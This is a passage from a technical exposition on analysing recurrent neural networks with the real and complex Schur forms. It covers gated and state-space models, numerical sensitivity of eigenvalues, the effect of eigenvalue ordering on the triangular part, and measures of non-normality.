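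Over several steps, a small change then passes through a different Jacobian each time:

```
δ(t) = J(t) J(t−1) … J(1) δ(0)
```

Measuring how fast the network moves along its path does not replace this calculation, because contraction along the path does not imply contraction in other directions. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) points this out and compares the gain along the path with the largest gain in any direction. In the two-unit example above, a change along the first unit shrinks to a quarter in one step, while a change along the second does not shrink.

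A Schur form that is correct at one step may explain little about the whole run. In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Hannagan (2026) studied the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that spends 50 internal steps on an image. Hannagan froze the network's memory at a given step, found the fixed point of the resulting map, and computed the Jacobian there. The largest eigenvalue modulus had a median of 0.15, yet the Jacobian could stretch some directions by a median factor of 3.2. The eigenvalues accounted for 2% of the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm, and T accounted for the rest.

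The couplings in T were real and look like a hidden chain, but they did not cause the wave of activity that travels across this network's neurons. When Hannagan ordered the neurons by their position in the chain at the middle step, the order had almost no relation to when each neuron peaked (correlation −0.08). The memory changes at every step, and the Jacobian and its Schur modes change with it.

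### Gated networks

LSTMs and GRUs have no single recurrent matrix. A GRU has three, one for each of its two gates and one for the proposed new content. With s for the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, ⊙ for multiplication unit by unit, and dots for inputs and offsets, its update is

```
z = s(W_z h(t) + …)                     update gate
r = s(W_r h(t) + …)                     reset gate
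y = W_h (r ⊙ h(t)) + …
h(t+1) = z ⊙ h(t) + (1 − z) ⊙ φ(y)
```

Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, give the Jacobian. With [v] for the diagonal matrix with v on its diagonal, and h for h(t), it is

```
J = [z] + [(1−z) ⊙ φ′(y)] W_h ([r] + [h ⊙ r′] W_r) + [(h − φ(y)) ⊙ z′] W_z
```

where r′ and z′ are the slopes of the two gates. The term [z] multiplies no recurrent matrix. If the update gate is near 1, J is near the identity and the GRU holds its state, whatever the eigenvalues of W_h.

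At rest, with h = 0 and no input or offset to the content, the Jacobian J reduces to [z] + [1−z] W_h [r]. If W_h is the rotation R, and z is 0.9 and r is 0.5 for both units, the eigenvalues of J are 0.9 ± 0.05i, with an angle of 3.2 degrees. The state then takes 113 steps to make a full turn and has decayed almost to zero by the end of it, whereas W_h alone would imply a full turn every four steps with no decay.

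An LSTM has four recurrent matrices and two states, the cell c and the output h, so its Jacobian is 2N×2N:

```
J = [  [f]        G                       ]
    [  [m ⊙ f]    [m] G + [o′ ⊙ φ(c)] W_o ]

G = [f′ ⊙ c_old] W_f + [i ⊙ φ′(y)] W_h + [i′ ⊙ φ(y)] W_i,      m = o ⊙ φ′(c)
```

Here f, i and o are the forget, input and output gates, y is the input to the proposed content, and c_old is the cell one step earlier. At c = 0 the term with W_o vanishes, and the lower half of J is the upper half with each row multiplied by an entry of m, so at least N of the 2N eigenvalues are exactly zero. These zeros arise only because h is a copy of c passed through a gate, so they are not evidence of a delay line.

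Can and colleagues worked out how the gates shape the eigenvalues of the Jacobian when all weights are random. The GRU's update gate and the LSTM's forget gate can gather eigenvalues near 1, while the GRU's reset gate and the LSTM's input and output gates mainly control the largest eigenvalue modulus. Training may change this, so the Jacobian should be computed for each trained network.

A linearisation at a fixed point approximates the network only for a short time. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) reports that an LSTM's linearisation at the nearest fixed point predicted the next state with an error of around 10%. Over many steps the errors added up, and the predicted trajectory separated from the LSTM's.

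### Linear recurrences and state-space models

State-space models are sequence models whose layers update their state linearly, with the nonlinearities placed between layers. The slopes within a layer are therefore all 1, and its transition matrix describes exactly how the state carries over from one step to the next. According to *A Novel Schur Decomposition-Based Weight Projection Method* (Vanegas, Lensu and Ruiz, 2026), these models began with a fixed triangular matrix, which later models such as S4 and Mamba used mainly as a starting point for training. Mamba's transition matrices are diagonal, so T = 0, which makes them fast to run and easy to keep stable. Real entries on the diagonal can't produce a gradual rotation, but a complex entry acts like a rotation block.

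Vanegas and colleagues keep a full matrix. After every training batch, they compute its real Schur form, replace any diagonal block whose eigenvalues have modulus above 1 with the nearest stable block, and leave T, the part above the diagonal blocks, unchanged. A layer trained this way can contain both rotations and chains.

A diagonal layer can still produce a response that grows before it decays. The first section's matrix with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8 turned a pulse into 10·(0.9^t − 0.8^t), which rises to 2.7. A diagonal layer with the same eigenvalues gives exactly this output if the readout weighs its two modes by 10 and −10. Because the layer is linear, any invertible change of coordinates is allowed, and such changes preserve the eigenvalues but not T. The triangular part of a linear layer therefore depends partly on the coordinates in which someone stored it. (A true delay line is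 an exception, since no change of coordinates makes it diagonal.)

Couplings return when layers are stacked. Let W₁ and W₂ be the transitions of two layers, and let f stand for everything between them:

```
h₁(t+1) = W₁ h₁(t) + input
h₂(t+1) = W₂ h₂(t) + f(h₁(t+1))
```

A small change δ₁ in the lower layer becomes W₁δ₁ one step later. It changes the upper layer by F W₁δ₁, where F is the Jacobian of f. A change in the upper layer never reaches the lower one. With the upper layer listed first, the joint matrix is

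```
[ W₂   F W₁ ]
[ 0     W₁  ]
```

The joint matrix is block-triangular for any W₁, W₂ and f. Further layers add blocks above the diagonal but none below it, because signals pass only from lower layers to higher ones. If every layer is diagonal with real entries, the joint matrix is already in Schur form, with the layers' eigenvalues in B and the connections between layers in T.

These couplings can matter even when each layer has only one unit. If both units have a self-connection of 0.9 and F is 1, a pulse of size 1 in the lower layer produces activity of t·0.9^t in the upper layer after t steps, which peaks at about 3.5 at the ninth and tenth steps. The stack therefore amplifies the pulse, even though each layer on its own is normal and decays steadily.

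The zero block disappears if the model's output becomes its next input, as in text generation, because the top layer then influences the bottom one.

### Eigenvalue spectra in sequence models

In *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models*, Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues (2025) compared six architectures. S4 and the LRU have fixed transitions, Mamba-2 has transitions that depend on the input, and the other three are forms of attention. Attention computes new weights for all earlier inputs at each step, but one can rewrite it as a recurrence that multiplies the whole state by a single number, which can exceed 1. Rickenbach and colleagues trained the models on five tasks and recorded the distribution of eigenvalue moduli before and after training.

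On tasks that need long memory, such as classifying an image from its pixels one by one, the models that did well had many eigenvalues near 1. On recalling specific pairs and predicting text, the successful models also had many eigenvalues near zero, which let them discard irrelevant information. S4 and the LRU rarely had any near zero and did worse than attention on both of these tasks. Training moved most models' eigenvalues far from their initial values.

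In a more direct test, Rickenbach and colleagues greyed out pixels in 890 images that an attention model had classified correctly. Greying out pixels with eigenvalues near 1 caused about five times as many errors as greying out the same number with low eigenvalues. This supports a link between eigenvalues and what the model retains. The comparison across tasks is weaker evidence because it rests on correlations among a few models, all of which did poorly at evaluating long nested lists of operations, one of the tasks. The analysis also uses only the eigenvalues' moduli, so it does not separate rotation from plain decay.

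The metric is based on a formula in which the influence of an old input depends on the product of the eigenvalues at every step since it arrived. The formula requires all the transitions to share the same eigenvectors. Rickenbach and colleagues also assume that these eigenvectors are perpendicular, which excludes non-normal matrices. The formula still holds without that assumption, but recurrent models with eigenvalue moduli of at most 1 can then re-amplify an old input, contrary to their conclusion. The response that rises to 2.7 is an example, even in its diagonal version.

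Their setup also shows why the transition matrix may not contain all of a layer's memory. Mamba-2 layers include a convolution of width four, which combines the current input with the previous three. When run step by step, the layer must store those three inputs in a delay line outside the transition matrix. With added convolutions, Mamba-2 and softmax attention learned the recall task with one layer instead of two.

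When transitions depend on the input, a single spectrum may not show the order of events. A unit that multiplies its state by 0.99 at each of a hundred steps keeps 37% of it. A unit that multiplies by 1 at ninety-nine steps and by 0 at one step has the same average multiplier but keeps nothing from before the zero. For diagonal transitions, multiplying the eigenvalues along the sequence solves this problem.

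If the transitions do not share eigenvectors, even that fails. Consider a layer that alternates between

```
[ 0  0 ]      and      [ 0  2 ]
[ 2  0 ]               [ 0  0 ]
```

All the eigenvalues of both matrices are zero, and applying either matrix alone would bring the state to zero in two steps. Applied alternately, they take (1, 0) to (0, 2) and then to (4, 0), so the state quadruples every two steps. This growth is visible only in the product of the matrices.

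### A short guide

Before choosing, check whether outputs feed back into the units, and include that loop if they do.

| Situation | Matrix to analyse |
|---|---|
| Linear recurrence with fixed weights | W |
| tanh units with low activity, or ReLU units that all stay active | W |
| Activity that settles, or moves slowly near a fixed point | J at that point, with the input present there |
| Activity that keeps moving | J at visited states, and their product over the period of interest |
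| GRU | The full N×N Jacobian |
| LSTM | The full 2N×2N Jacobian |
| Transitions that depend on the input | The product of the transitions along real sequences |
| Several layers, when the question concerns the whole model | The joint block-triangular matrix |

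## Computing a Schur form that can be compared between networks

The Schur form makes networks easier to compare because renumbering the units leaves B and T unchanged. If P is the permutation matrix for the renumbering, the weight matrix becomes P W P^T, which equals (PQ)(B + T)(PQ)^T, so only the order of Q's rows changes. But one matrix has many Schur forms, so two programs can return a different T for the same network. Rounding errors can also change the eigenvalues of a strongly non-normal matrix by a large amount. From here on, W stands for the matrix the analyst has chosen, whether a weight matrix or a Jacobian.

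### Where diagonalisation fails

The eigenvectors would be a simpler choice of coordinates. If W has N independent eigenvectors, it equals V Λ V^(−1), where the columns of V are the eigenvectors and Λ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. In these coordinates, no direction influences any other, and there is no T to interpret.

The trouble comes from V^(−1), which converts a state into amounts of each eigenvector. With every eigenvector scaled to length 1, the condition number of V is the most that V can stretch a vector divided by the least. It is 1 if the eigenvectors are perpendicular. If it is 1,000, a relative error in the state can become up to 1,000 times larger in the amounts. Take the first section's example and move its second eigenvalue μ towards the first:

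```
W = [ 0.9   1 ]
    [  0    μ ]
```

| μ | Second eigenvector | Condition number of V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | (−10, 1) | 20 |
| 0.89 | (−100, 1) | 200 |
| 0.899 | (−1000, 1) | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | none | V does not exist |

In the last row, (1, 0) is the only eigenvector direction. A matrix without N independent eigenvectors is called defective and cannot be diagonalised. But W hardly changes from one row to the next, and because it is already in Schur form, its Schur form hardly changes either.

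Christodoulou (2022) states the general rule that a matrix is more non-normal the more its eigenvectors align. Diagonalisation therefore works worst on the networks where chains matter most. The delay line C, with one eigenvector direction for three units, is as defective as a 3×3 matrix can be. (Non-normal and defective are different properties, although Sengupta and Friston (2018), in *How Robust are Deep Neural Networks?*, use the second word for both. With μ = 0.8 the matrix is non-normal and still has two independent eigenvectors.)

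Computed eigenvectors also come with a weaker guarantee. According to Netlib, which hosts the standard software for these problems, each computed eigenvector is exact for a matrix very close to W, but that matrix can differ from one eigenvector to the next, so there may be no single nearby matrix that has all the computed eigenvectors.

### The QR algorithm

Even for a defective matrix, the Schur form has an orthogonal Q, whose condition number is 1. Programs compute the form with the QR algorithm, which John Francis and Vera Kublanovskaya developed independently in the late 1950s. The program first changes coordinates so that everything more than one place below the diagonal is zero. It then repeats two operations:

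```
A_k     = Q_k R_k                       (Q_k orthogonal, R_k upper triangular)
A_(k+1) = R_k Q_k = Q_k^T A_k Q_k
```

The second line multiplies the two factors in reverse order. This is another orthogonal change of coordinates, so the eigenvalues stay the same. In the basic version, each round shrinks an entry just below the diagonal by roughly the ratio of the moduli of the two eigenvalues it separates. The eigenvalues in a complex-conjugate pair have equal moduli, so the entry between them does not vanish and a 2×2 block remains. Practical programs subtract eigenvalue estimates along the way to speed up convergence. Q is the product of all the coordinate changes.

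SciPy and MATLAB both compute the Schur form with a function called `schur`, which relies on LAPACK, a free library of linear algebra routines. LAPACK's *dhseqr()* carries out the iterative stage. Programs that only need eigenvalues often rescale the units first to even out the rows and columns. NAG, a publisher of numerical software, warns against doing this when computing the Schur form, because the rescaling is not orthogonal.

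Kerg and colleagues avoided computing Schur forms because of the amount of computation and the stability problems. These concerns apply mainly to training, where the form would have to be recomputed at every update, although Vanegas and colleagues do compute it after each batch. An analyst needs to compute it only a few times per trained network.

The QR algorithm is backward stable. According to Netlib's *Overview* of the error bounds, the computed eigenvalues and invariant subspaces (spaces that the matrix maps into themselves) are exact for a slightly altered matrix W + E. The size of E is at most the product of the size of W, the rounding error (about 10^(−16) in double precision), and a factor that depends on N. Multiplying out Q(B + T)Q^T therefore reproduces W almost to the last digit.

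### Why the eigenvalues can still be wrong

A tiny E does not guarantee a tiny change in the eigenvalues. Take a delay line of 100 units with link weight 1, whose eigenvalues are all zero, and add a connection of strength 10^(−16) from the last unit back to the first. One trip around the loop now multiplies a pulse by 10^(−16), so every eigenvalue satisfies

```
λ^100 = 10^(−16)
```

The hundred solutions all have modulus 0.69, and their angles are 3.6 degrees apart. A pulse in the first unit travels through both networks identically for 99 steps. At the hundredth step, one network has no activity and the other holds a pulse of size 10^(−16). An analyst who looked only at these hundred eigenvalues would instead report rotations that decay by 31% per step.

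The split between B and T changes as well. Perpendicular changes of coordinates preserve the sum of squared entries, which gives an identity that Hennequin and colleagues use for the complex Schur form:

```
sum of w_ij²  =  sum of |λ_k|²  +  sum of |t_ij|²
```

For the delay line, the left side is 99, one for each link, and all of it belongs to T. After the change, the eigenvalues account for 48 and the couplings for 51. A change no larger than a rounding error has moved about half of this total from the feedforward part to the part that is supposed to describe rotation.

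LAPACK can report how sensitive each eigenvalue λ is to errors in W. The measure is s, the cosine of the angle between the eigenvalue's ordinary eigenvector and its left eigenvector y, which satisfies y^T W = λ y^T. According to Netlib, a small enough error E in W changes an isolated eigenvalue by roughly ‖E‖/s. For normal matrices s is 1. In the example with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8, s is 0.1, so the error in the eigenvalue is about ten times ‖E‖. In the altered delay line, s is about 8·10^(−15).

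Most networks store their weights in single precision or less, which makes the problem worse. Single precision has a relative rounding error of about 6·10^(−8), and a return connection of that strength would put the hundred eigenvalues at modulus 0.85. Converting the weights to double precision before the analysis avoids further loss of precision but does not recover what was already lost to rounding.

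Sengupta and Friston looked for this sensitivity in trained networks by plotting pseudospectra, which show where the eigenvalues can move when the matrix changes by at most a given amount. They trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs to add numbers, judge film reviews and classify images row by row. The trained recurrent matrices were non-normal, and in the film review task tiny changes could push eigenvalues out of the unit circle. Rescaling the matrices brought the eigenvalues back inside but made them more sensitive. For the LSTMs and GRUs, they analysed individual weight matrices, so we cannot infer from their results how sensitive the eigenvalues of the full Jacobian are.

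### A one-way coupling between excitation and inhibition

Murphy and Miller (2009), in *Balanced Amplification*, showed how a Schur form can change the interpretation of a network. Their simplest model has one excitatory and one inhibitory population, each of which drives both populations:

```
W = [ 4   −4.4 ]
    [ 4   −4.4 ]
```

The entries suggest strong feedback everywhere. Now describe the state by the sum of the two activities and their difference, along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. W multiplies the sum direction by 4 − 4.4 = −0.4. It turns the difference direction into 4 + 4.4 = 8.4 times the sum direction. With the sum as the first mode,

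```
B + T = [ −0.4   8.4 ]
        [   0     0  ]
```

The feedback loops nearly cancel, leaving a self-connection of −0.4 and a one-way coupling 21 times as strong. If excitation briefly exceeds inhibition, the difference drives both populations up together, and their joint activity then dies down because inhibition is slightly stronger.

Murphy and Miller's model runs in continuous time, and each population leaks at rate 1. An initial difference of 1 decays as e^(−t), while the sum follows 21·(e^(−t) − e^(−1.4t)). The sum peaks at 2.6 after 0.84 time constants and then decays about as fast as a single population would on its own. The eigenvalues, −0.4 and 0, do not show this growth. The eigenvectors, (1, 1) and (1.1, 1), are less than three degrees apart, and the eigenvector matrix V has a condition number of 42.

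A larger example contains both a one-way coupling and a rotation. *Learning spatiotemporal signals using a recurrent spiking network that discretizes time* reduces a spiking network to three excitatory clusters and one inhibitory group. The clusters form a ring in which each drives the next more strongly than the previous one. For one choice of the model's parameters, the matrix and its real Schur form are

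```
    [  1      1      2     −4.4 ]            [ −0.4   9.9    0      0    ]
W = [  2      1      1     −4.4 ]    B + T = [   0     0     0      0    ]
    [  1      2      1     −4.4 ]            [   0     0    −0.5   −0.87 ]
    [ 1.33   1.33   1.33   −4.4 ]            [   0     0     0.87  −0.5  ]
```

The Schur form shows structure that is hard to see in W. In the first mode all four groups are equally active, and in the second the clusters oppose the inhibitory group. The coupling of 9.9 between these two modes is again Murphy and Miller's mechanism. The last two modes contain only differences among the three clusters, and they form a true rotation block, which carries activity around the ring. The zeros between the two pairs of modes mean that neither pair affects the other.

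### Blocks that are not rotations

The real Schur form has the advantage over the complex one that every mode is a pattern of activity the network could produce. But it can hide a strong coupling inside a 2×2 block, which is why T = 0 does not prove that a matrix is normal. A more extreme case than the one in the first section is

```
[   0     4 ]
[ −0.25   0 ]
```

which has the same eigenvalues as the quarter-turn R but stretches (0, 1) fourfold. Such blocks are not confined to contrived cases, because standard software makes no attempt to return pure rotations.

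LAPACK's *dlanv2()* brings every complex block into the form

```
[ a   b ]
[ c   a ]          with b and c of opposite sign
```

but b and c need not be equal in size, and the routine returns the example above unchanged. No better choice of perpendicular modes would help, since such a change cannot make a non-normal block normal. From the standard form one can read

```
modulus            r = √(a² + |b c|)
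angle              θ, with cos θ = a/r
hidden coupling    | |b| − |c| |
```

The hidden coupling is the size of the entry that appears above the diagonal when one converts the block to complex Schur form, which is 3.75 here. With r = 1, the state moves around an ellipse rather than a circle, and the ratio of the ellipse's axes is √(|b|/|c|) = 4.

The neuroscience model in *Cooperative coding of continuous variables in networks with sparsity constraint* reduces to two-dimensional dynamics with complex eigenvalues. Its complex Schur form shows a strong one-way coupling from a difference mode to a sum mode, much like Murphy and Miller's, but the real form of the same matrix would be a single 2×2 block with T = 0.

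Kerg and colleagues build their networks from blocks that are meant to be pure rotations, with r and θ as trainable parameters. In the formula they print, however, the triangular part also has an entry t inside the first block. If one takes it literally, that block is

```
[ r cos θ        −r sin θ ]
[ r sin θ + t     r cos θ ]
```

and r is no longer the eigenvalue modulus. With r = 1, θ = 90° and t = 0.5, the modulus is 1.22. If one leaves such entries out, r is the modulus again, but the formula then can't express stretched blocks, and so does not cover every matrix with complex pairs, as Kerg and colleagues say it does. It is safer to assemble the full matrix of such a network and compute its Schur form than to read r and θ off the parameters.

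### One matrix, several Schur forms

LAPACK's *Invariant Subspaces and Condition Numbers* notes that the Schur form depends on the order of the eigenvalues on the diagonal, which the user may choose. The choice affects T. Suppose a network has the Schur form

```
[ 0.9   1    0  ]
[  0   0.5   1  ]
[  0    0   0.1 ]
```

The third mode feeds the second, the second feeds the first, and each also retains part of its own content. To put the eigenvalue 0.5 first, the new first mode must be its eigenvector, which is 0.928 times the old first mode minus 0.371 times the old second. The new second mode is 0.371 times the old first plus 0.928 times the old second. The third mode still feeds the old second mode with weight 1, but that direction is now a mixture, so the coupling splits in two:

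```
[ 0.5   1    −0.371 ]
[  0   0.9    0.928 ]
[  0    0     0.1   ]
```

Both forms describe the same network and predict the same activity. The total squared coupling is 2 in both, because the sum of squared entries and the eigenvalues have not changed. (Its square root is Henrici's index.) But the second form has a link that skips a mode, and the pure chain is gone. The three eigenvalues allow six orders:

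| Order of eigenvalues | Second mode to first | Third to second | Third to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 | 1 | 0.928 | −0.371 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.928 | 1 | 0.371 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.928 | 1 | −0.371 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.9 | 1 | 0.928 | 0.371 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only two of the six orderings show a pure chain, and sorting by modulus produces one of them here by luck. If the original chain had the eigenvalues 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 in that order, sorting them from largest to smallest would introduce a skipping link of 0.371. A fixed sorting rule makes two networks comparable, but it may not give the simplest description of either.

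The order of the eigenvalues also determines which mode appears to have which self-connection. In Murphy and Miller's network, putting the eigenvalue 0 first rotates the modes by less than three degrees and leaves the coupling at 8.4, but it moves the self-connection of −0.4 from the receiving mode to the sending one.

The effect also appears in statistics. Hennequin and colleagues computed Schur forms of many random networks and found that, with an arbitrary choice of modes, the couplings into modes further downstream tended to be larger. They removed the trend by requiring the mode in which all units are equally active to come last in the direction of flow. The couplings into all the other modes then had the same variance. Without this step, someone comparing early and late parts of T might have mistaken the trend for a property of the networks.

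The Schur form is not unique even when the order of the modes is fixed. Reversing the sign of a mode reverses the signs of its couplings, so the sign of a single coupling means little. In a pure rotation block, rotating the two modes within their plane leaves the block unchanged but changes the individual couplings to and from it, though not the sum of their squares.

### Eigenvalues that are nearly equal

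When two eigenvalues are almost equal, rounding may decide which comes first, and their separate directions are unreliable. According to Netlib, the error in the direction of an eigenvector or an invariant subspace is about ‖E‖/sep, where sep measures how well its eigenvalues are separated from the rest. For a symmetric matrix, sep is the gap between its eigenvalues and the rest, but for a non-normal matrix it can be much smaller.

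The usual remedy is to treat such eigenvalues as one group. The group's average and its invariant subspace are often much less sensitive than the individual eigenvalues. In the altered delay line, for example, all hundred eigenvalues moved from 0 to modulus 0.69, but their average stayed exactly 0.

Netlib describes a bound that can be used to decide which eigenvalues belong together. If each computed eigenvalue is surrounded by a disk of radius N‖E‖/s, the true eigenvalues all lie in the union of these disks, and a connected cluster of k disks contains exactly k true eigenvalues. In the altered delay line, with ‖E‖ = 10^(−16), each disk has a radius of about 1.3, so the disks all overlap and the hundred eigenvalues form a single group. The distances between the eigenvalues are not enough to show this, since they are spread around a whole circle.

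The analyst should compare the couplings between groups as whole blocks of T instead of single entries. If one group has three modes and another has two, their couplings form a 3×2 or 2×3 block. Choosing different perpendicular modes within either group changes the block's entries but not their sum of squares or the block's singular values.

### The Jordan form

The real Jordan form, W = S J S^(−1), looks well suited to finding chains. J is block-diagonal, and S need not be orthogonal. A block of order 1 contains a single real eigenvalue or a single rotation. A block of higher order repeats one eigenvalue or rotation, with links of weight 1 between the copies. A delay line with link weight 1 is one such block, of order N with eigenvalue 0.

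*ParaRNN* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to sort the behaviour of trained networks into types. In networks that learned to forecast electricity transformer temperatures and weather, every block was first-order. In networks trained to classify images from a scrambled sequence of pixels, training quickly led to mostly first-order blocks, with rotations more common than real eigenvalues.

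These networks may still have contained chains, because higher-order Jordan blocks require exactly equal eigenvalues and the slightest change destroys them. The matrix with 0.9 twice on its diagonal is a single block of order 2. If one of the two values becomes 0.899, the Jordan form consists of two unconnected blocks of order 1, and the link between them appears only in S, whose condition number is at least 2,000. In the Schur form, the same change alters one entry by 0.001.

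Cai and colleagues prove that a random matrix with a continuous distribution has, with probability one, no rotation blocks above order 1 and no real blocks above order 2. Real blocks of order 2 also have probability zero, since the eigenvalues are almost surely distinct. We can therefore expect any trained matrix to have first-order blocks, whether or not it works as a delay line. This fits one of their simulations, in which the network that generated the data had only higher-order blocks, but the networks trained on its output still had mostly low-order ones.

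A compromise between the Jordan form and the Schur form is to remove the couplings between groups of eigenvalues and keep those inside each group. Netlib shows that, for b groups, choosing perpendicular directions within each group gives a condition number of at most b divided by the smallest s of any group, and that no choice of directions can bring it below 1 divided by that s. The groups separate cleanly if the smallest s is 0.5, but if it is 10^(−6), separating them would do as much damage as diagonalisation.

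### A procedure

1. Fix the convention. W should multiply a column vector. PyTorch stores recurrent weights this way, but Keras stores the transpose. A transposed matrix has the same eigenvalues, so the mistake is easy to miss, but all the couplings run backwards. In Murphy and Miller's network, the sum would seem to drive the difference.

2. Convert W to double precision and compute the real Schur form without rescaling the units. For each 2×2 block, record the modulus, the angle and the hidden coupling.

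3. Put the eigenvalues in order by a rule chosen before looking at T. Decreasing modulus is a reasonable choice, with ties broken by angle and each complex pair kept together. LAPACK's routine xTREXC moves one eigenvalue or 2×2 block to a new position, and xTRSEN moves a chosen set to the top left. Swapping the diagonal entries by hand does not work, because Q and T have to change with them.

4. Form groups of eigenvalues that the data can't separate. The routine described in *F08PBF (DGEESX)* returns s and sep for a selected group. For a trained network, ‖E‖ should reflect the precision of the stored weights, which is usually far lower than that of the computation.

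5. Verify the result after any reordering. Q^T Q should be the identity, everything below the diagonal blocks should be zero, and Q(B + T)Q^T should differ from W by a relative error of about 10^(−14) or less for a few hundred units. These tests catch programming errors and wrong conventions. They do not show that the eigenvalues are accurate, since the altered delay line would pass them all.

6. Add random noise to W at the level of its stored precision and compute the form again. If the moduli or the split between B and T shift noticeably, the analysis should rely on the powers of W, which describe what happens to a pulse over the steps that matter.

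7. Repeat the analysis under other orderings. A network with 50 blocks allows about 3·10^64 of them, so a random sample has to do, along with increasing modulus and order by angle. In the three-mode example, the total squared coupling of 2 survives every ordering, but the absence of a skipping link survives only two of the six.

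## Measuring the triangular part

The Schur form of a 100-unit network can have nearly 5,000 couplings between modes, and many of them change if the modes are ordered differently. Comparing networks therefore requires summaries of the triangular matrix T. These can measure the total size of the couplings, their arrangement or the growth they cause, and a network can score high on one measure and low on another.

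### The amount of non-normality

Henrici's index is the square root of the total squared coupling in the complex Schur form, which is what remains of the squared Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F² after subtracting the eigenvalues' share:

```
d(W) = √( ‖W‖_F² − sum of |λ_k|² )
```

In the real form, a 2×2 block with a on its diagonal and b and c beside it contributes 2a² + b² + c² to the norm. Its two eigenvalues account for 2a² + 2|bc|. The difference is (|b| − |c|)², the square of the block's hidden coupling, so

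```
d(W)² = ‖T‖_F² + sum over 2×2 blocks of (|b| − |c|)²
```

The second term can be the whole of it. Ghosh (2026), in *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics*, examines gradient descent with momentum on a single parameter, where the state consists of the parameter and its momentum. One choice of settings gives

```
[ 0.1   −0.162 ]
[ 5      0.9   ]
```

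The eigenvalues are a complex pair with modulus 0.95, so every state eventually decays. The matrix is a single 2×2 block, so T = 0. But d is 4.9, and the matrix can stretch a state by a factor of 5.1 in one step.

Reordering the modes leaves Henrici's index unchanged but can alter its division between T and the blocks. Suppose a third mode drives a pure quarter-turn:

```
[ 0   −1   1 ]              [ 0   0.71    0    ]
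[ 1    0   0 ]     or       [ 0    0    −1.41  ]
[ 0    0   0 ]              [ 0   0.71    0    ]
```

Both are Schur forms of the same network, with the eigenvalue 0 last on the left and first on the right. On the left, T contains a single coupling of 1 and the block is a pure rotation. On the right, T contains a coupling of 0.71 and the block has a hidden coupling of 0.71. The index is 1 in both cases. Once the order of the eigenvalues is fixed, the division of coupling between T and the block is well defined, because any 2×2 matrix with complex eigenvalues has an essentially unique standard shape (*The delocalization of eigenvectors of real elliptic matrices*, 2026).

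Larger weights give a larger d, so comparisons between networks need the normalised index d/‖W‖_F, which *Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks* (2018) uses for systems of different sizes. It runs from 0 for a normal matrix to 1 for a matrix whose eigenvalues are all zero, such as a delay line. (*The Frequency Response of Networks as Open Systems* (2025) gives the value 1 for any triangular matrix, but that holds only if the diagonal is zero. The triangular matrix with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8 and a coupling of 1 has an index of 0.64.)

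A network with a low index can still contain a chain. A delay line of 100 units with link weight 1 has an index of 1. Connecting the last unit back to the first with weight 1 turns the line into a ring, which is normal, so the index falls to 0. A return weight of only 0.01 lowers the index from 1 to 0.28. In all three networks, a pulse that enters at the first unit moves along the chain in the same way for the first 99 steps.

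Other measures of non-normality can disagree with Henrici's, as *The connection between non-normality and trophic coherence in directed graphs* (2024) warns. A common one is the Frobenius norm of W W^T − W^T W, which is zero for normal matrices. For the 100-unit delay line it is √2, which is small compared with the squared Frobenius norm of W, 99. The delay line is almost normal by this measure because adding one link would make it a ring, which is normal. By Henrici's measure, however, it is as non-normal as a matrix can be.

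### How the couplings are arranged

Orhan and Pitkow point out that Henrici's index does not identify which structure makes a matrix non-normal. A simple way to look for a chain is to average the couplings at each distance k from the diagonal:

```
m(k) = mean of |entry (i, i+k)| over i = 1, …, N−k
```

The absolute value is necessary because the sign of a coupling depends on the arbitrary signs of the modes. For a delay line with link weight w, m(1) = w and every other m(k) is zero. A peak at distance one therefore seems to indicate a delay line.

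But rotation blocks produce the same peak. A block that rotates the state by θ and scales it by r has an entry −r·sin θ immediately above the diagonal. In a network made only of rotations, these entries fill every other place at distance one, and the places between blocks contain zero. If r is 1 and the angles are uniform around the circle, the average of |sin θ| is 2/π, or about 0.64. Then m(1) is about 0.32, even though the network has T = 0 and no delay line. Kerg and colleagues plotted such a profile for a network trained on text and acknowledge that its first off-diagonal mixes both kinds of entry.

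The profile must therefore leave out all entries inside the blocks. Counting distance in blocks instead of modes is better still. Suppose each plane in a chain of rotation blocks passes its content unchanged to the next plane. The couplings then connect mode 3 to mode 1 and mode 4 to mode 2, so the chain appears at distance two in m(k). A different choice of directions within the planes would spread it over distances one to three. Taking the root-mean-square entry of each coupling block T_ij, and averaging these values at each block distance j − i, puts the chain at distance one for any choice of directions.

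The values of m still depend on the order of the modes. The three-mode chain in the previous section has m(1) = 1 and m(2) = 0 in its original order. Putting the eigenvalue 0.5 first changes them to 0.96 and 0.37.

Orhan and Pitkow worked with the units directly instead of using the Schur form. They sent a pulse into the network, sorted the units by when their activity peaked, and averaged the weights between units at each separation in that order. A delay line gives a single peak at a separation of one, from earlier units to later ones. A ring gives the same profile except for its one closing link, even though it is a pure set of rotations. The profile can therefore show that activity moves through the units in sequence, but not whether the content disappears at the end.

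### How much the state can grow

The largest singular value of W, written ‖W‖ without the F, is the largest factor by which W can stretch a state in one step. If it is at most 1, no state ever grows. If it is above 1, some state grows at the first step, and the maximum of ‖W^k‖ over k is the largest factor by which any starting state can grow over any number of steps.

| Matrix | d/‖W‖_F | Largest singular value | Peak of ‖W^k‖ |
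|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation R | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Delay line, 100 units, w = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delay line, 100 units, w = 1.05 | 1 | 1.05 | 125 |
| Eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8, coupling 1 | 0.64 | 1.49 | 2.76 |
| 100 modes, 50 separate pairs, links of 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 modes, one chain of 50 links of 2 | 1 | 2 | 10^15 |

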